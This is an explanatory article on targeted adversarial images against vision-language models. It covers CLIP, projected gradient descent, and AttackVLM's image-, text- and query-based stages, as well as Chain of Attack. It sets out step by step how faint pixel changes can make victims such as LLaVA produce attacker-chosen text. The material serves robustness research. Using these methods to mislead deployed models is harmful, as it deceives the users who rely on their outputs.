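# Targeted adversarial images built with CLIP: AttackVLM, Chain of Attack and their limits

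## What is CLIP, and how can small pixel changes alter its output?

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, usually too faintly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model produces a wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that output in advance, such as making the model describe a photograph of a street as a sea otter. Researchers first studied adversarial images on classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. They also work on vision-language models, which take an image, usually with some text, and answer in text.

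Two published attacks on vision-language models can work without contact with the model they are meant to fool. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttackVLM, and *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more elaborate successor. In both, the attacker alters an image until a public network such as CLIP represents it much like a chosen target, then gives the image to another model, hoping it makes the same error.

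### How CLIP learns to match pictures with sentences

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and that vector is the input's embedding. CLIP (short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Their embeddings have the same length, so one can compare a picture directly with a sentence. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

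$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). A batch of N image-text pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a text, of which only N are true pairs. Each training step adjusts the image and text encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. The team used a batch size of 32,768, so each batch contained more than a billion false pairings.

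The loss works like a very long multiple-choice test. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image i and text j, multiplied by a scale factor that CLIP also learns. Then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image i fits its own text better than any other text in the batch, and the second is small when text i fits its own image best. Radford and colleagues capped the scale factor at 100. At that cap, a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes one text about 148 times (e⁵) as probable as another, so the matching text can be the most probable even when its similarity to the image is modest. This is why similarities of 0.3 can count as good matches below.

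Radford and colleagues first tried to train the model to predict the exact words of each caption. They then switched to a contrastive objective, in which the model chooses the right caption from a batch. On their measure, this change made a simple baseline four times as efficient. The contrastive task is also less demanding. The encoder has to place natural photographs near their captions, but nothing in the loss constrains where it places a photograph carrying a faint engineered pattern. The team varied the training images only by taking random square crops.

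### Global embeddings and patch tokens

Many CLIP image encoders are Vision Transformers, an architecture that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language processing. The encoder cuts an image of height H and width W into HW/P² squares of P by P pixels. It maps each square to a vector and adds information about the square's position. The vectors that represent the squares inside the encoder are called patch tokens. In the CLIP variant ViT-L/14, the squares measure 14 by 14 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image yields 256 patch tokens. In ViT-B/32, they measure 32 by 32 pixels, so the same image yields 49.

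One extra vector, the class token, passes through the layers alongside them. Each layer lets every token draw on every other, so altered pixels in one corner can affect the tokens for the whole picture. After the last layer, CLIP multiplies the class token by a projection matrix (*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, 2023). The result is the global embedding, a single vector for the entire image that CLIP compares with sentences during training. It has 512 numbers in ViT-B/32 and 768 in ViT-L/14 (*Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*, 2025).

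### How an encoder's error reaches the answer

CLIP by itself writes nothing. It matters here because developers have built its image encoder into models that do. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, is the simplest case. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected CLIP's ViT-L/14 to a language model, Vicuna, through a single matrix W:

$$H = W\,Z$$

Z is the grid of patch tokens that the encoder produces from the image, and H is a sequence of vectors with the same dimension as the language model's word embeddings. The language model generates its answer from H and the embedded words of the user's question. Its architecture does not need to change, because the visual tokens function as additional context (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026).

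Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained W and the language model together on examples of instructions and replies. They did not change the encoder's weights in either stage. LLaVA therefore contains CLIP's image encoder as OpenAI released it, and anyone can download the same weights and study them.

The later LLaVA-1.5 keeps this layout but takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), each image becomes 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, which matches a grid of 24 by 24 patches. In both versions of LLaVA, the language model receives the patch tokens and never the projected global embedding. The same layers produce the tokens and the embedding, so a change that disturbs one will probably disturb the other, though perhaps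 not in the direction an attacker wants.

The language model's only information about the picture is the encoder's output. If the encoder's output for a picture of a street resembles its output for a picture of an otter, only clues in the question could help the language model correct the mistake.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered 500 photographs by at most 4 units per pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, to spoil LLaVA-1.5's captions. The model's score on CIDEr, which rates captions by their agreement with human ones, fell from 115.5 to 3.1. They then replaced the image encoder with one they had retrained to resist such changes, kept the connecting network and the language model the same, and attacked again. The score under attack was now 40.9. Their attack used gradients of the complete model, so the first result alone doesn't show how much of the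 weakness came from the encoder. But since only the encoder differed between the two tests, the higher second score shows that the original encoder accounted for a large part of it.

### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Security researchers call such a list of assumptions a threat model. An attack's success rate means little without one. Zhao and colleagues specify the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks under the same headings.

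The victim is the model the attacker wants to mislead. With full, or white-box, access, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the attacker doesn't have the weights and instead builds the image using only a surrogate, a public model such as CLIP. The attack then relies on transfer, meaning that the image also succeeds on the victim.

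The two papers define black-box access differently. Zhao and colleagues' definition includes attacks that send the victim model many images and use its answers, as AttackVLM does in an optional second stage. Xie and colleagues say that such querying can count as grey-box because it extracts information from the victim, and they build their images without it.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a chosen answer or one close to it in meaning. Targeted attacks are far harder without access to the victim model, but can be easy with it. Schlarmann and colleagues, who had access, got LLaVA-1.5 to output an exact string of their choice in all 150 trials, with changes of at most 2 units per value. They used 10,000 optimisation steps per image and report that 500 steps worked much less well.

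Papers on targeted attacks often measure success in two ways. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the victim model's answer and the target sentence. The attack success rate is the share of images that a human or automatic judge counts as having produced the wanted answer. Both measures are less reliable than they sound, partly because papers use different judges and thresholds.

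Last comes the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single pixel value may change:

$$\lVert x_{\text{adv}}-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the original image and x_adv the altered one. AttackVLM uses ε = 8 by default, about 3% of the full pixel range, and the attacker may not change the text of the question. The size of ε is only a rough guide to whether people can see the changes. Zhao and colleagues describe changes of 8 as visually imperceptible, but Schlarmann and colleagues write that a user paying close attention could already notice changes of 4, and they call only changes of 2 completely imperceptible.

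### Projected gradient descent

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that moves the embedding furthest towards the target. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update in this form:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

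The attacker wants to increase L, which in a targeted attack on CLIP can be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current image and the target. (The method is called descent because maximising L is the same as minimising −L.) Each round goes as follows.

1. The attacker computes the gradient of L with respect to the image. For every pixel value, this gives the rate at which L would rise if that value rose a little.
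2. The sign function discards the size of each entry and keeps only plus or minus. Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step α in whichever direction helps.
3. The projection Π clips the result. If a value started at 120 and the budget is 8, it has to stay between 112 and 128, so a step to 129 ends at 128. Values must also remain within 0 to 255.

The sign step suits a budget that limits each pixel value separately, because even a value with a weak gradient contributes something, and using its full allowance doesn't reduce the allowance for the others. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took one such step of size ε and called it the fast gradient sign method. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, since the helpful direction changes as the image changes. The Chain of Attack update,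 as Xie and colleagues print it, has no sign function and adds the gradient multiplied by a step size.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the best possible change. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their images were small (handwritten digits and 32 by 32 photographs), so applying these results to CLIP is an extrapolation. The end points also lay far apart from one another. Many different changes can therefore score about equally well on one network, and a high score on a surrogate does not show how well any one of them will work on a victim.

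### Why changes of 3% add up

A simplified calculation shows how small pixel changes can have a large effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If these are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Suppose a model computes a linear score by multiplying each value by a weight and adding the products. If the weights are equal in size, some positive and some negative, and the weight vector has length 1, each weight has a magnitude of 1/√150,528, or about 1/388.

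Suppose the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 0.031 and lowers every value with a negative weight by as much. Each product adds 0.031/388 to the score, which is next to nothing, but there are 150,528 of them and all push the same way:

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\frac{150{,}528}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}=\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2$$

With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by only 8/255, or about 0.03, which is 388 times less. Both alterations change every value by the same amount and could look much alike as noise on a screen, but they differ in the direction of those changes.

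Goodfellow and colleagues argued more generally that the effect on the score can grow with the number of values, even when the largest change to any one value stays fixed. They also found that training a network on images with random noise barely helped against adversarial images. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network. Training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%.

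The equal weights in this example favor the attacker because they give the largest possible gain for a weight vector of length 1. If a few pixels carried most of the weight, the aligned change would produce a smaller gain.

Real encoders are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear around a given image for this account to explain adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on networks made of many linear pieces. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction did, which contradicts the strict form of the assumption. The figure of 12.2 also has no direct counterpart in CLIP, where a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. Only part of this account carries over to CLIP. An image allows an enormous number of small adjustments,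 a gradient gives the helpful sign for nearly all of them at once, and PGD can adjust its steps when the gradient changes direction.

Small pixel changes are enough to alter CLIP's output. Schlarmann and colleagues used CLIP's ViT-L/14 model to classify ImageNet photographs by comparing each with sentences of the form "A photo of" followed by a class name. Accuracy fell from 74.9% to 0.0% when they changed each pixel value by at most 2 units. Zhao and colleagues ran a targeted attack with full access to ViT-B/32, pairing 50,000 photographs with unrelated sentences. The attack raised the similarity between photograph and sentence from 0.142 to 0.570, compared with 0.313 for pictures that an image generator made from the same sentences.

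## How does AttackVLM build an adversarial image?

Zhao and colleagues designed AttackVLM to test how robust open vision-language models are. They studied the case they consider most realistic and dangerous, a targeted attack with only black-box access. They built their images using public models such as CLIP and BLIP (another network trained on pictures and text), then tested them on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, BLIP-2, UniDiffuser and Img2Prompt. They conclude that developers should look for such flaws more thoroughly before deploying their models.

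AttackVLM takes clean photographs from ImageNet and pairs each with a target sentence chosen at random from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The sentence is unrelated to the photograph, so a victim model that interprets the photograph correctly will almost never produce the target by chance. The budget is 8, and the attack runs 100 steps of projected gradient descent, changing pixel values by 1 at each step.

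### Sentence or picture as the target

AttackVLM has two objectives that need only a surrogate. Write f for the surrogate's image encoder, g for its text encoder, x for the clean photograph and c for the target sentence. Image-text matching, or MF-it (MF stands for "matching features"), pulls the altered image towards the embedding of the sentence:

$$\max_{\lVert x_{\text{adv}}-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),\,g(c)\big)$$

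Image-image matching, or MF-ii, first turns the sentence into a picture. A text-to-image model h, in most of the experiments Stable Diffusion, draws h(c), and the attacker aims at the embedding of that drawing:

$$\max_{\lVert x_{\text{adv}}-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),\,f(h(c))\big)$$

An attacker who starts from a sentence may have no photograph that matches it, but a text-to-image model can generate a matching image. The image also adds details that the sentence doesn't specify, and its embedding reflects them. For example, if the sentence mentions an otter in a river, the image will also have particular lighting, a particular riverbank and an angle of view.

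In MF-ii, the attacker uses only the drawing's embedding and never blends the drawing's pixels into the photograph. MF-ii images generally transfer better than MF-it images, and the full version of AttackVLM starts from MF-ii images.

### The loop, line by line

Before the loop starts, the attacker computes the embedding of the target drawing and scales it to length 1. This vector stays fixed throughout. The attacker also creates an array Δ of zeros, with one entry for each pixel value of the photograph.

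1. The attacker adds Δ to the clean photograph and clips the sum to the range 0 to 255. In the first round, the result is the clean photograph itself.
2. The surrogate's image encoder turns this image into an embedding, which the attacker also scales to length 1.
3. The inner product of the two vectors gives the cosine similarity between the current image and the target.
4. Backpropagation, the procedure that networks use in training to compute gradients, carries the derivative of that number back through the encoder to the pixels. The encoder's weights do not change.
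5. Every entry of Δ goes up or down by 1, depending on the sign of its gradient. The attacker then clips Δ to the range −8 to 8.

After 100 rounds, the attacker adds the final Δ to the photograph to produce the finished image. Building it requires only the surrogate network. The attacker doesn't need to know which model will process the image or what question will accompany it, and can try the same file on any number of victim models.

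MF-it uses the same loop. The only difference is that the fixed vector comes from the text encoder.

### The gradient of cosine similarity

Step 4 hides the part that decides which pixels go up and which go down. Let z be the current embedding before scaling, û the same vector scaled to length 1, and t̂ the target embedding, also of length 1. The similarity is

$$s=\frac{z\cdot\hat t}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

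Both the numerator and the denominator depend on z. The quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_z s=\frac{\hat t}{\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{(z\cdot\hat t)\,z}{\lVert z\rVert^3}=\frac{1}{\lVert z\rVert}\big(\hat t-s\,\hat u\big)$$

The term s û is the part of the target direction that lies along the current embedding. Subtracting it leaves only the part at right angles to that embedding, since the inner product with û is then s − s = 0. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama et al., 2025) states the same result for networks in training and adds that the gradient has length sin θ/‖z‖, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings.

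The subtraction changes how much each pixel counts in the attack. Take a two-dimensional embedding û = (1, 0), with length 1, and a target t̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.6, and its gradient with respect to the embedding is (0, 0.8). Suppose that raising pixel A moves the embedding in the direction (1, 0), and raising pixel B moves it in the direction (−0.5, 0.5).

Changing pixel B turns the embedding towards the target and has an effect of 0.4 on the cosine. Changing pixel A has no effect on the cosine, because it only makes the embedding longer. But pixel A's push has a larger inner product with the target, 0.6 against 0.1 for pixel B, so an attacker who maximised the inner product without scaling would put most of the effort into pixel A.

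To get from the embedding to the pixels, write J for the matrix of derivatives of each embedding number with respect to each pixel value. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x s=\frac{1}{\lVert z\rVert}\,J^{\top}\big(\hat t-s\,\hat u\big)$$

The factor 1/‖z‖ is positive and the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect the signs. Draganov and colleagues show that ordinary gradient steps on cosine similarity make less progress when embeddings are long or when the angle to the target is already small, which slows training. The gradient scales with the sine of that angle, which is 0.95 at a similarity of 0.3 and 0.44 at 0.9. AttackVLM avoids this slowdown because it uses only the gradient's signs, so each pixel value moves by 1 in either case.

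### What the other 92 steps do

The attack runs for 100 steps, but a pixel value that moves by 1 in the same direction at every step reaches its limit of 8 after eight. If similarity were a linear function of the pixels, the gradient's signs would never change and the remaining 92 steps would have no effect. Any improvement after the eighth step therefore depends on the encoder being nonlinear, which makes the best direction for one pixel depend on the values of the other pixels.

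A value that started at 120 and has risen to its limit of 128 stays there while its gradient remains positive. If other pixels change enough to turn its gradient negative, the value starts to fall, and after 16 steps in that direction it reaches its lower limit of 112. A value whose gradient keeps changing sign stays somewhere between the two limits. The first eight steps therefore use much of the allowed change, and the later steps mostly revise the changes already made.

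The revisions need not settle down. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, rewrite the sign update as an ordinary gradient update:

$$\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)=\frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\,g_i$$

Here g_i is the gradient for one pixel value and α is the fixed step. The effective step size is α/|g_i|, which grows as the gradient shrinks. Standard optimisation methods instead take smaller steps near a maximum. A sign-based attack can therefore overshoot the best point repeatedly without landing on it.

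This can make the attack less effective on the victim model. Tao and colleagues attacked one image classifier and tested the resulting images on another. The basic sign method's success rate peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% after 20. They recommend a rule that never increases the effective step size for any pixel value. Their test was untargeted, though, so any wrong label counted as success, and it used a budget of 16.

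A targeted attack has to move an image's embedding further than an untargeted one, because it must bring the embedding close to a chosen target rather than just away from the correct one. Zhao and colleagues found that some of their failed images succeeded when they ran the attack for more steps. The step counts used for classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how long AttackVLM should run.

### Refining the image with the victim's answers

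Up to this point, the attacker has had no feedback from the victim. If the surrogate's gradient leads to an image that the victim interprets differently, the attacker can't correct the mistake. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) had already identified this inability to adjust as a reason transfer attacks on classifiers often fail, and they combined the surrogate's gradients with queries to the victim. Tianyu Pang worked on both that paper and AttackVLM.

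AttackVLM's optional second stage, MF-tt, starts from the finished MF-ii image. Its objective compares two texts. Write p(x) for the victim's answer to image x, with the question held fixed, and define

$$S(x)=\cos\big(g(p(x)),\,g(c)\big)$$

The attacker wants to raise S, the similarity between what the victim answers and what the attacker wants it to answer. The text encoder g is public, so the attacker can compute S for any answer. The gradient of S is another matter, because it would have to pass through the victim. MF-tt therefore estimates it from trial and error:

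$$\nabla S(x_{\text{adv}})\approx\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[S(x_{\text{adv}}+\sigma\delta_n)-S(x_{\text{adv}})\big]\,\delta_n$$

Each δ_n is an array of random numbers the same size as the image, and σ scales it. Zhao and colleagues use N = 100 and σ = 8. The attacker queries the victim with the current image and then with 100 randomly altered copies, and scores all the answers against the target sentence.

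Suppose the target is "an otter in a river" and the answer to the current image scores 0.45. With one altered copy of the image, the victim's answer mentions an animal and the score rises to 0.55, so that copy's random pattern gets a weight of 0.10, the change in score. Another copy lowers the score to 0.40, so its pattern gets a weight of −0.05, which favours the opposite change. A copy that doesn't change the answer gets a weight of zero. The attacker adds up the weighted patterns, uses the sum in place of the gradient for one PGD step, and repeats the process with new random patterns.

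That σ is large for this field. On the same scale of 0 to 255, the random changes that Cheng and colleagues used on classifiers were typically about 0.03 per pixel value, roughly 300 times smaller. But in their setting, the attacker can see the classifier's loss, which shifts a little with every change to the image. A vision-language model's output is text, which often stays exactly the same after a tiny change, so the attacker learns nothing.

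Large changes make the gradient estimate less accurate, because the formula matches the true gradient only as σ approaches 0. When the changes are as large as the whole budget, the formula gives the average trend of S over a wide neighbourhood of the current image. Some of the altered copies also fall outside the budget, but only the image that the attacker keeps has to stay within it.

### How much can 100 queries reveal?

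Even with small changes, 100 random directions cover very little of the space of possible images. A theorem by Cheng and colleagues makes this precise. When the random directions are uniform and σ is close to 0, N queries in D dimensions recover, on average, a share of the squared gradient equal to

$$\frac{N}{D+N-1}$$

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, D is 150,528, and 100 queries recover about 0.07%. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.026 between the estimated gradient and the true one.

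Even a gradient estimate that poor can be useful. In the simplified linear model with equal weights, where the best change within a budget of 8 raised the score by 12.2, signs taken from such an estimate would be right for about 51% of the pixel values, compared with 50% for guessing. Over 150,528 values, that small surplus adds up to a gain of about 0.25, or eight times the typical effect of random noise. A real victim is not linear and its answers change in jumps, so the calculation doesn't predict the gain in a real attack.

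It also helps that MF-tt starts from an image already altered using the surrogate. In tests on classifiers, Cheng and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradient was most useful early in an attack and became less so as the image changed. This supports AttackVLM's order of using the surrogate first and querying the victim model afterwards. Cheng and colleagues' own method combines the two at every step by tilting its random directions towards the surrogate's gradient, while AttackVLM draws its random directions without using the surrogate.

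Zhao and colleagues run eight such steps. Each needs 100 answers for the altered copies and one for the current image, so an adversarial image takes 8 × 101 = 808 queries. When Cheng and colleagues attacked three classifiers, plain random estimation needed an average of 673 to 1,309 queries per successful image, and adding the surrogate's gradient reduced this to between 265 and 745. The query counts are similar, but those attacks were untargeted, and a query to a vision-language model takes longer because the model has to generate a sentence each time.

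### What the queries buy

Zhao and colleagues report the CLIP score between the victim model's answer and the target sentence, averaged over several of CLIP's text encoders. The table lists this score for three victim models. UniDiffuser generates text from images and images from text. Img2Prompt describes an image in words and passes the description to a language model.

| Victim | MF-ii alone | MF-ii, then MF-tt | Gain |
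|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.043 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.476 | 0.791 | 0.315 |
| LLaVA | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.142 |

The baseline for these scores is roughly 0.4 to 0.46, which is what the three victims' descriptions of the unaltered photographs score against the unrelated targets. MF-ii alone therefore raised the score a great deal on UniDiffuser and almost not at all on Img2Prompt or LLaVA. The queries helped most on the models where MF-ii had helped least, and they account for nearly the whole effect on Img2Prompt.

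The evaluation may overstate all three gains because it measures nearly what MF-tt maximises, the similarity between the answer and the target sentence in the embedding space of a CLIP text encoder. Averaging over several encoders makes it harder to score well by exploiting the quirks of one, but they are all CLIP encoders. An attack usually looks better on the quantity it optimises than on an independent test, such as asking people whether the answer means what the attacker wanted.

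The two stages also share one perturbation budget. After MF-ii, many pixel values are already at or near their limits, so MF-tt cannot make roughly half of the changes it computes for them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fixing the total budget at 8 and splitting it between the stages in different proportions. A suitable split worked better than giving the whole budget to either stage.

### Why MF-tt is no longer pure transfer

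The attacker makes an MF-ii image without using the victim model, but refines an MF-tt image using about 800 of the victim's answers, which fits it to that particular model. The MF-tt score therefore shows how well an attacker can do with repeated access to the victim. It is much weaker evidence of whether the error carries over from CLIP without such access. There is also no reason to expect the refined image to work equally well on a model that the attacker did not query.

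To use MF-tt, an attacker must be able to send the victim hundreds of nearly identical images, which a company running the victim as a service could notice or limit. A pure transfer attack sends the victim each image only once. When Xie and colleagues tested Chain of Attack, they also called each victim once per image, and they compared their results with MF-ii, which has the same access. Comparing their scores with the right-hand figures for AttackVLM would mean comparing attackers with different access.

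### What the perturbation looks like

Zhao and colleagues subtracted the clean photograph from the adversarial image and amplified the difference to make it easy to see. They found no visible trace of the target, and captioning models given the amplified difference as a picture did not describe the target either.

The loop adjusts the pattern only to turn the embedding of this photograph, in this encoder, towards the target. The pattern doesn't have to look like anything to a person, so the attack doesn't work by hiding a small picture inside a large one. The pattern also seems finely tuned, since adding random noise to it weakens the attack.

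The missing trace may make the attack weaker as well as harder to notice. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined perturbations that had failed to transfer and described them as close to uniform noise, without clear semantic detail. A pattern that relies on features specific to the surrogate is unlikely to have the same effect on other models.

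To see how the change affects a victim model, Zhao and colleagues used GradCAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a model's output. GradCAM weights the features in one layer using the gradient of the output with respect to those features, then projects the weighted sum back onto the image. Researchers can use it to study an attack, but it requires the model's weights, so an attacker without access to them can't use it.

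The heat map for the adversarial image differed from the one for the clean photograph, even though the two pictures look alike to a person. The perturbation had changed which parts of the scene the model relied on. This is consistent with the model interpreting the whole image differently, rather than making a mistake only in the last few words of its answer.

Zhao and colleagues attach a caveat to this evidence, with good reason. A heat map shows which regions influence the model's output, but not what the model identifies in them. If the highlighted area moves from one part of a street to another, that does not show that the model now identifies an otter there. GradCAM also depends on local gradients, which the attack manipulates. The maps illustrate the perturbation's effect on a few example images but do not explain why it had that effect.

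## Why does matching a target image transfer better than matching a target sentence?

The attacker wants the victim model to produce a target sentence, so matching the adversarial image to that sentence (MF-it) seems more direct than matching it to an image of what the sentence describes (MF-ii). MF-it scores far higher on the surrogate model. Zhao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between images and target sentences on five public models, including CLIP with an older type of image encoder (RN50).

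| Surrogate | Clean photograph | Drawing of the target | MF-ii image | MF-it image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |
| ALBEF | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.451 |

The order reverses on the victim models. The next table gives the CLIP scores of their answers, which are higher than the figures above because each one measures the similarity between two texts.

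| Victim | Clean photograph | MF-it image | MF-ii image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

MF-ii leads on all six victim models, but its margin varies widely. MF-it achieves 85% of MF-ii's gain over the clean photograph on UniDiffuser, but about a quarter on MiniGPT-4. Neither attack has much effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt, so their results are weak evidence about which attack is better.

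The printed MF-it results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals on all five text encoders, although the two models differ in every other row. This is probably a copying error, and it affects the largest margin in the table. The results for UniDiffuser and MiniGPT-4 show the same reversal and don't depend on the duplicated figures.

### Where the sentence does as well

Xie and colleagues ran both objectives as baselines for Chain of Attack. They report CLIP scores multiplied by 100 and a success rate judged by a language model. ViECap and SmallCap are image captioners.

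| Victim | CLIP score, MF-it | CLIP score, MF-ii | Success, MF-it | Success, MF-ii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallCap | 55.8 | 65.8 | 22.1% | 47.1% |
| ViECap | 77.0 | 75.4 | 69.3% | 76.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 44.7 | 44.9 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44.6 | 45.2 | 2.7% | 3.6% |

The reversal is clear on SmallCap. On ViECap, MF-it has the higher CLIP score but the lower success rate. This can happen because the CLIP score is an average, so a smaller number of very close answers can raise it above the score of an attack that succeeds more often but less exactly. The answers may also share words with the target without having its meaning. On the smaller LLaVA, MF-it has the higher success rate, but both rates are so low that the difference hardly matters.

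Xie and colleagues also tested UniDiffuser, where MF-ii did better, 90.0% to 80.2%. Their CLIP scores for that model are nearly identical to AttackVLM's, so the scores may not be an independent replication.

### Why 0.570 is a warning

On ViT-B/32, an MF-it image matches its target sentence much better (0.570) than a picture generated from that sentence does (0.313). The extra similarity must come from how this encoder responds to engineered patterns, not from a better depiction of the target, and another encoder may respond differently.

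*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) pushed this effect further by optimising a single image to match many captions at once. Each of ten famous paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title and at most 0.20 with another's. An image optimised from random noise scored about 0.54 with all ten titles, and an altered photograph, with a budget of 15, scored between 0.45 and 0.49. In a similar test with 25 ImageNet classes, the altered photograph outscored 99.76% of the real photographs of those classes.

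MF-ii images look much more ordinary by this measure, scoring 0.302, just below the drawing's 0.313. The comparison is a little unfair to MF-it, though, because only MF-it maximises similarity to the sentence, which is what the score measures. Zhao and colleagues don't report how similar the MF-ii images are to the drawing, and that figure might be just as unnatural as MF-it's score.

A firmer difference is in the targets. MF-ii aims at the embedding of an actual picture, so at least one ordinary picture, the target itself, has a similarity of 1. Ordinary pictures don't come close to the sentence embedding that MF-it aims at. MF-it keeps optimizing even after the altered image matches the sentence as well as a real picture would, which raises the similarity above what real pictures reach.

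### Overfitting to the surrogate

Zhao and colleagues write that MF-it's weaker transfer "suggests overfitting", meaning that the image relies on peculiarities of the surrogate. On its own, this mostly restates the result. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, where they also matched altered images to text. One of their models was ImageBind, which extends CLIP to sound and other kinds of input. In ImageBind, real photographs had an average similarity of 0.29 to their labels, while images altered with a budget of 8 reached 0.92 with unrelated labels.

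Zhang and colleagues then tested transfer with a budget of 16. Images built on a Vision Transformer version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, always fooled ImageBind, whose image encoder started out as a CLIP Vision Transformer. The same images never fooled an OpenCLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, and images built on the ResNet-50 model never fooled either of the Vision Transformers. A text-matched image can therefore depend heavily on the type of network the attacker used.

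Their other results show that an unnaturally high similarity isn't a problem in itself. When they gave ImageBind's embeddings of the altered images to a picture generator, a classifier recognised the target in 64% of the resulting pictures. With embeddings of ordinary photographs, it recognised the correct subject in 42%. So text matching can work very well when the downstream model uses the encoder that the attacker optimised against. It runs into difficulty when the encoder changes, as we would expect from overfitting.

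This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the same transfer test with target images, so their results don't show that image matching overfits less.

### Sentences as bags of words

Zhao and colleagues introduced MF-ii for a different reason. They cite research suggesting that models such as CLIP may treat a sentence as a bag of words, ignoring word order, so that "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" mean the same thing. If so, a sentence's embedding would be a poor target, because it would not specify who is eating what.

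*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested models on pictures with two captions each, one correct and one with its parts swapped. When the swap exchanged the properties of two objects, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door", CLIP picked the correct caption 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the swap reversed a relation, CLIP's accuracy averaged 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs.

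They also shuffled the words in the captions of a standard image-caption matching test, and most models' scores barely fell. CLIP is trained on this kind of task. Few batches will contain both "a horse eating grass" and "grass eating a horse", so the encoders can usually find the right caption from the objects alone.

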